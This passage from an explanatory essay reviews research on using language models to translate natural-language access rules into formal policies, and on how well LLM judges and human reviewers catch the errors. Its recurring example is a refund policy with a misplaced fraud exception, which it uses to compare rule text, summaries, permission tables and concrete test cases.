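Another test used real access rules. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) translated 714 sentences from the requirements for a health-record system, a course-registration system and conference software into Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a US standard that stores a policy as a network of users, resources and permissions.

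A fixed template, rather than a language model, translated each extracted rule back into English, so the wording could not drift towards the source sentence. A language model then judged whether the source sentence stated that rule, and five simple checks tested for known kinds of mistake. Anything suspicious went to a person.

The translations of 31 sentences contained a serious error. The check flagged 75 sentences (10.5%) for review, including 26 of those 31. Of the other 49 flagged sentences, 24 had minor problems and 25 were correct. An expert would find a serious error in about one in three of the sentences they reviewed, which seems a reasonable use of their time.

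Three of the five errors that got through were missing conditions, which is worrying for the retailer. The translations had dropped a condition in only four sentences, so the check missed three of the four. A rule that is missing a condition can look right because it stays close to the wording of the original sentence. For example, "the agent may refund an order if the account is not under fraud review" contains the words "the agent may refund an order", so a judge who asks only whether the sentence states the rule may accept it.

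Checking each rule against its sentence also can't reveal a missing prohibition, because there is no rule to translate back into English. Finding one requires starting from each sentence and looking for the rule that enforces it. Habib and colleagues' simple checks did some of this. The most common error was recording that a system contained some information without recording who could see it, and the checks written for that error caught most instances.

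A second judge from a different model family found 24 of the 31 errors. Together, the two judges missed four, so adding the second helped very little.

Habib and colleagues counted an error as found once the check had flagged it. They didn't test whether a reviewer would recognise it. If reviewers recognise a share r of the flagged errors, the number that remain is

31 − 26r

This is five with perfect reviewers, but 18 if they recognise only half. The judge's one-line reason for each flag may help. In a separate test with deliberately inserted errors, 81% of the reasons for correct flags named both the wrong resource and the right one. But a reviewer who comes to rely on the reasons might accept a bad one.

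### How a fluent summary can hide an error

The misplaced fraud exception, in which the policy blocks small refunds to suspect accounts but lets a manager approve any refund, shows how this can happen. A model might summarise the policy in any of these ways:

- "The agent may refund up to $200, or more with a manager's approval. Accounts under fraud review are excluded." This is false, because it applies the exclusion to both kinds of refund. It is also exactly what the officer hopes to read.
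- "The agent may refund up to $200, except to accounts under fraud review, and any amount that a manager has approved." This is accurate. An officer who takes for granted that suspect accounts get no refunds could still read the exception as covering the whole sentence.
- "The agent issues refunds within the approved limits and fraud controls." This is too vague to be wrong, so it can't reveal anything.

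Automated judges can be lenient about vagueness too. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026), a model compared answers taken from program code with answers taken from a written specification. It could accept an exact threshold and a general statement about checking the limit as agreeing. One test asked about 90 facts from the code, first in business language and then in the code's own terms. The code and specification answers agreed for 44.4% of the facts with the business wording, but for only 22.2% with the code's terms. Business language probably made the questions easier to answer, but the researchers warn that it could also add or remove context, so higher agreement doesn't prove that the meaning survived.

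None of these studies directly shows that a fluent summary makes people approve a policy they would otherwise have rejected. The closest evidence comes from the first robot study, where participants preferred the English version but were not significantly more accurate with it. Hurley and colleagues also cite a 2023 review of research on explaining AI systems, in which people performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust.

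### One mistake, four displays

The officer could see the policy with the misplaced exception as rule text, an English summary, a table of effective permissions, or a set of concrete cases.

| Display | What it shows about the mistake | What experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Rule text | Rule 2 has no fraud exception, which the officer has to notice | 39% to 71% correct on each question in the PolicySummarizer study |
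| English summary | Depends on the wording | Literal English was not significantly better than a formula |
| Effective permissions | A cell reads "approved, under review: allow" | Large gains on complex tasks for students and engineers |
| Concrete cases | "A manager approves $350 for an account under review. Should the agent pay?" | Some useful results, but no comparison with the other three |

No published experiment appears to have compared all four, whether or not the participants were programmers. The evidence for tables comes mostly from people with technical training, and a table alone doesn't ensure that people understand a policy. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* mentions an attempt to turn an entire website privacy policy into a grid of icons and colours, which did not improve comprehension. *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program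 Differences* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents displays that help people without technical training compare two sets of if-then rules by their outcomes. An officer choosing between two versions of a refund policy could use similar displays.

### Deciding cases before seeing the policy's answer

Unlike the other displays, cases let the officer decide each one before learning what the policy does. Software then compares the officer's answers with the policy's decisions and shows the disagreements. The policy stays hidden until the officer has answered, much as back-translation hides the requirement from the model. This should reduce approval bias, because the officer has nothing on the screen to approve, but no experiment here tests that.

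The robot studies suggest that the officer shouldn't choose the cases alone, since people who made up their own examples did not become more accurate. Choosing cases at random is also inefficient, because a short random list will probably miss a rare mistake.

A solver can instead look for requests that plausible versions of the policy decide differently. Suppose it is unclear whether the $200 limit applies to each refund or each order, whether a manager can overrule a fraud review, and whether approved refunds count towards the limit. That leaves eight possible policies. The $350 case separates the four in which a manager can overrule a review from the four in which a manager can't. If every question divides the remaining policies in half, k policies need

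log₂ k

questions, so three are enough here. This works only if the officer answers correctly and one of the eight is the policy the officer wants. A rule that nobody thought of, such as the ban on approving refunds to relatives, would not be among them.

There is some evidence that experts can answer such questions. Erata and colleagues asked questions such as which discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000, where the code gave 15% and a faulty specification might give 20%. Five specialists reviewed 24 apparent errors found this way. A majority confirmed 15 and rejected seven, and the vote was tied on two. The specialists often disagreed, mainly about screens and navigation, but they unanimously confirmed six of the seven apparent errors in data and business rules, which are closer to a refund policy. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*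 (2023), engineers at Bosch found formal notation difficult, but those with a background in formal methods could find and fix inconsistent specifications when given an explained counterexample.

People can also answer cases carelessly. Yan's participants decided on actions one at a time and still approved some they had earlier said they never wanted. The software could repeat a few cases with different names and amounts, and treat inconsistent answers as a sign that the officer is tired or hasn't settled the question.

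### An experiment that could settle it

In a useful experiment, researchers would recruit compliance and operations staff and first record their intent by asking them which refunds on a list they would approve. Each person would then review policies, some that match those decisions and some with a deliberate mistake, such as a missing prohibition or a misplaced exception. The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of the four displays and ask how confident they were in each verdict.

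Studies would have to report how often people approve a faulty policy separately from how often they reject a correct one, because overall accuracy can hide a high rate of faulty approvals. If 90% of the policies are correct, a reviewer who approves all of them is 90% accurate but misses every faulty policy.

The researchers could test whether fluency hides errors by giving different people different summaries of the same faulty policy. One summary would state the fault plainly, one would be accurate but easy to misread, and one would describe the policy as if the fault weren't there. If people approve the policy mainly when the summary is wrong, better back-translation would help. If they also approve it when the summary is accurate, the problem is how people read, and the officer would be better off deciding cases.
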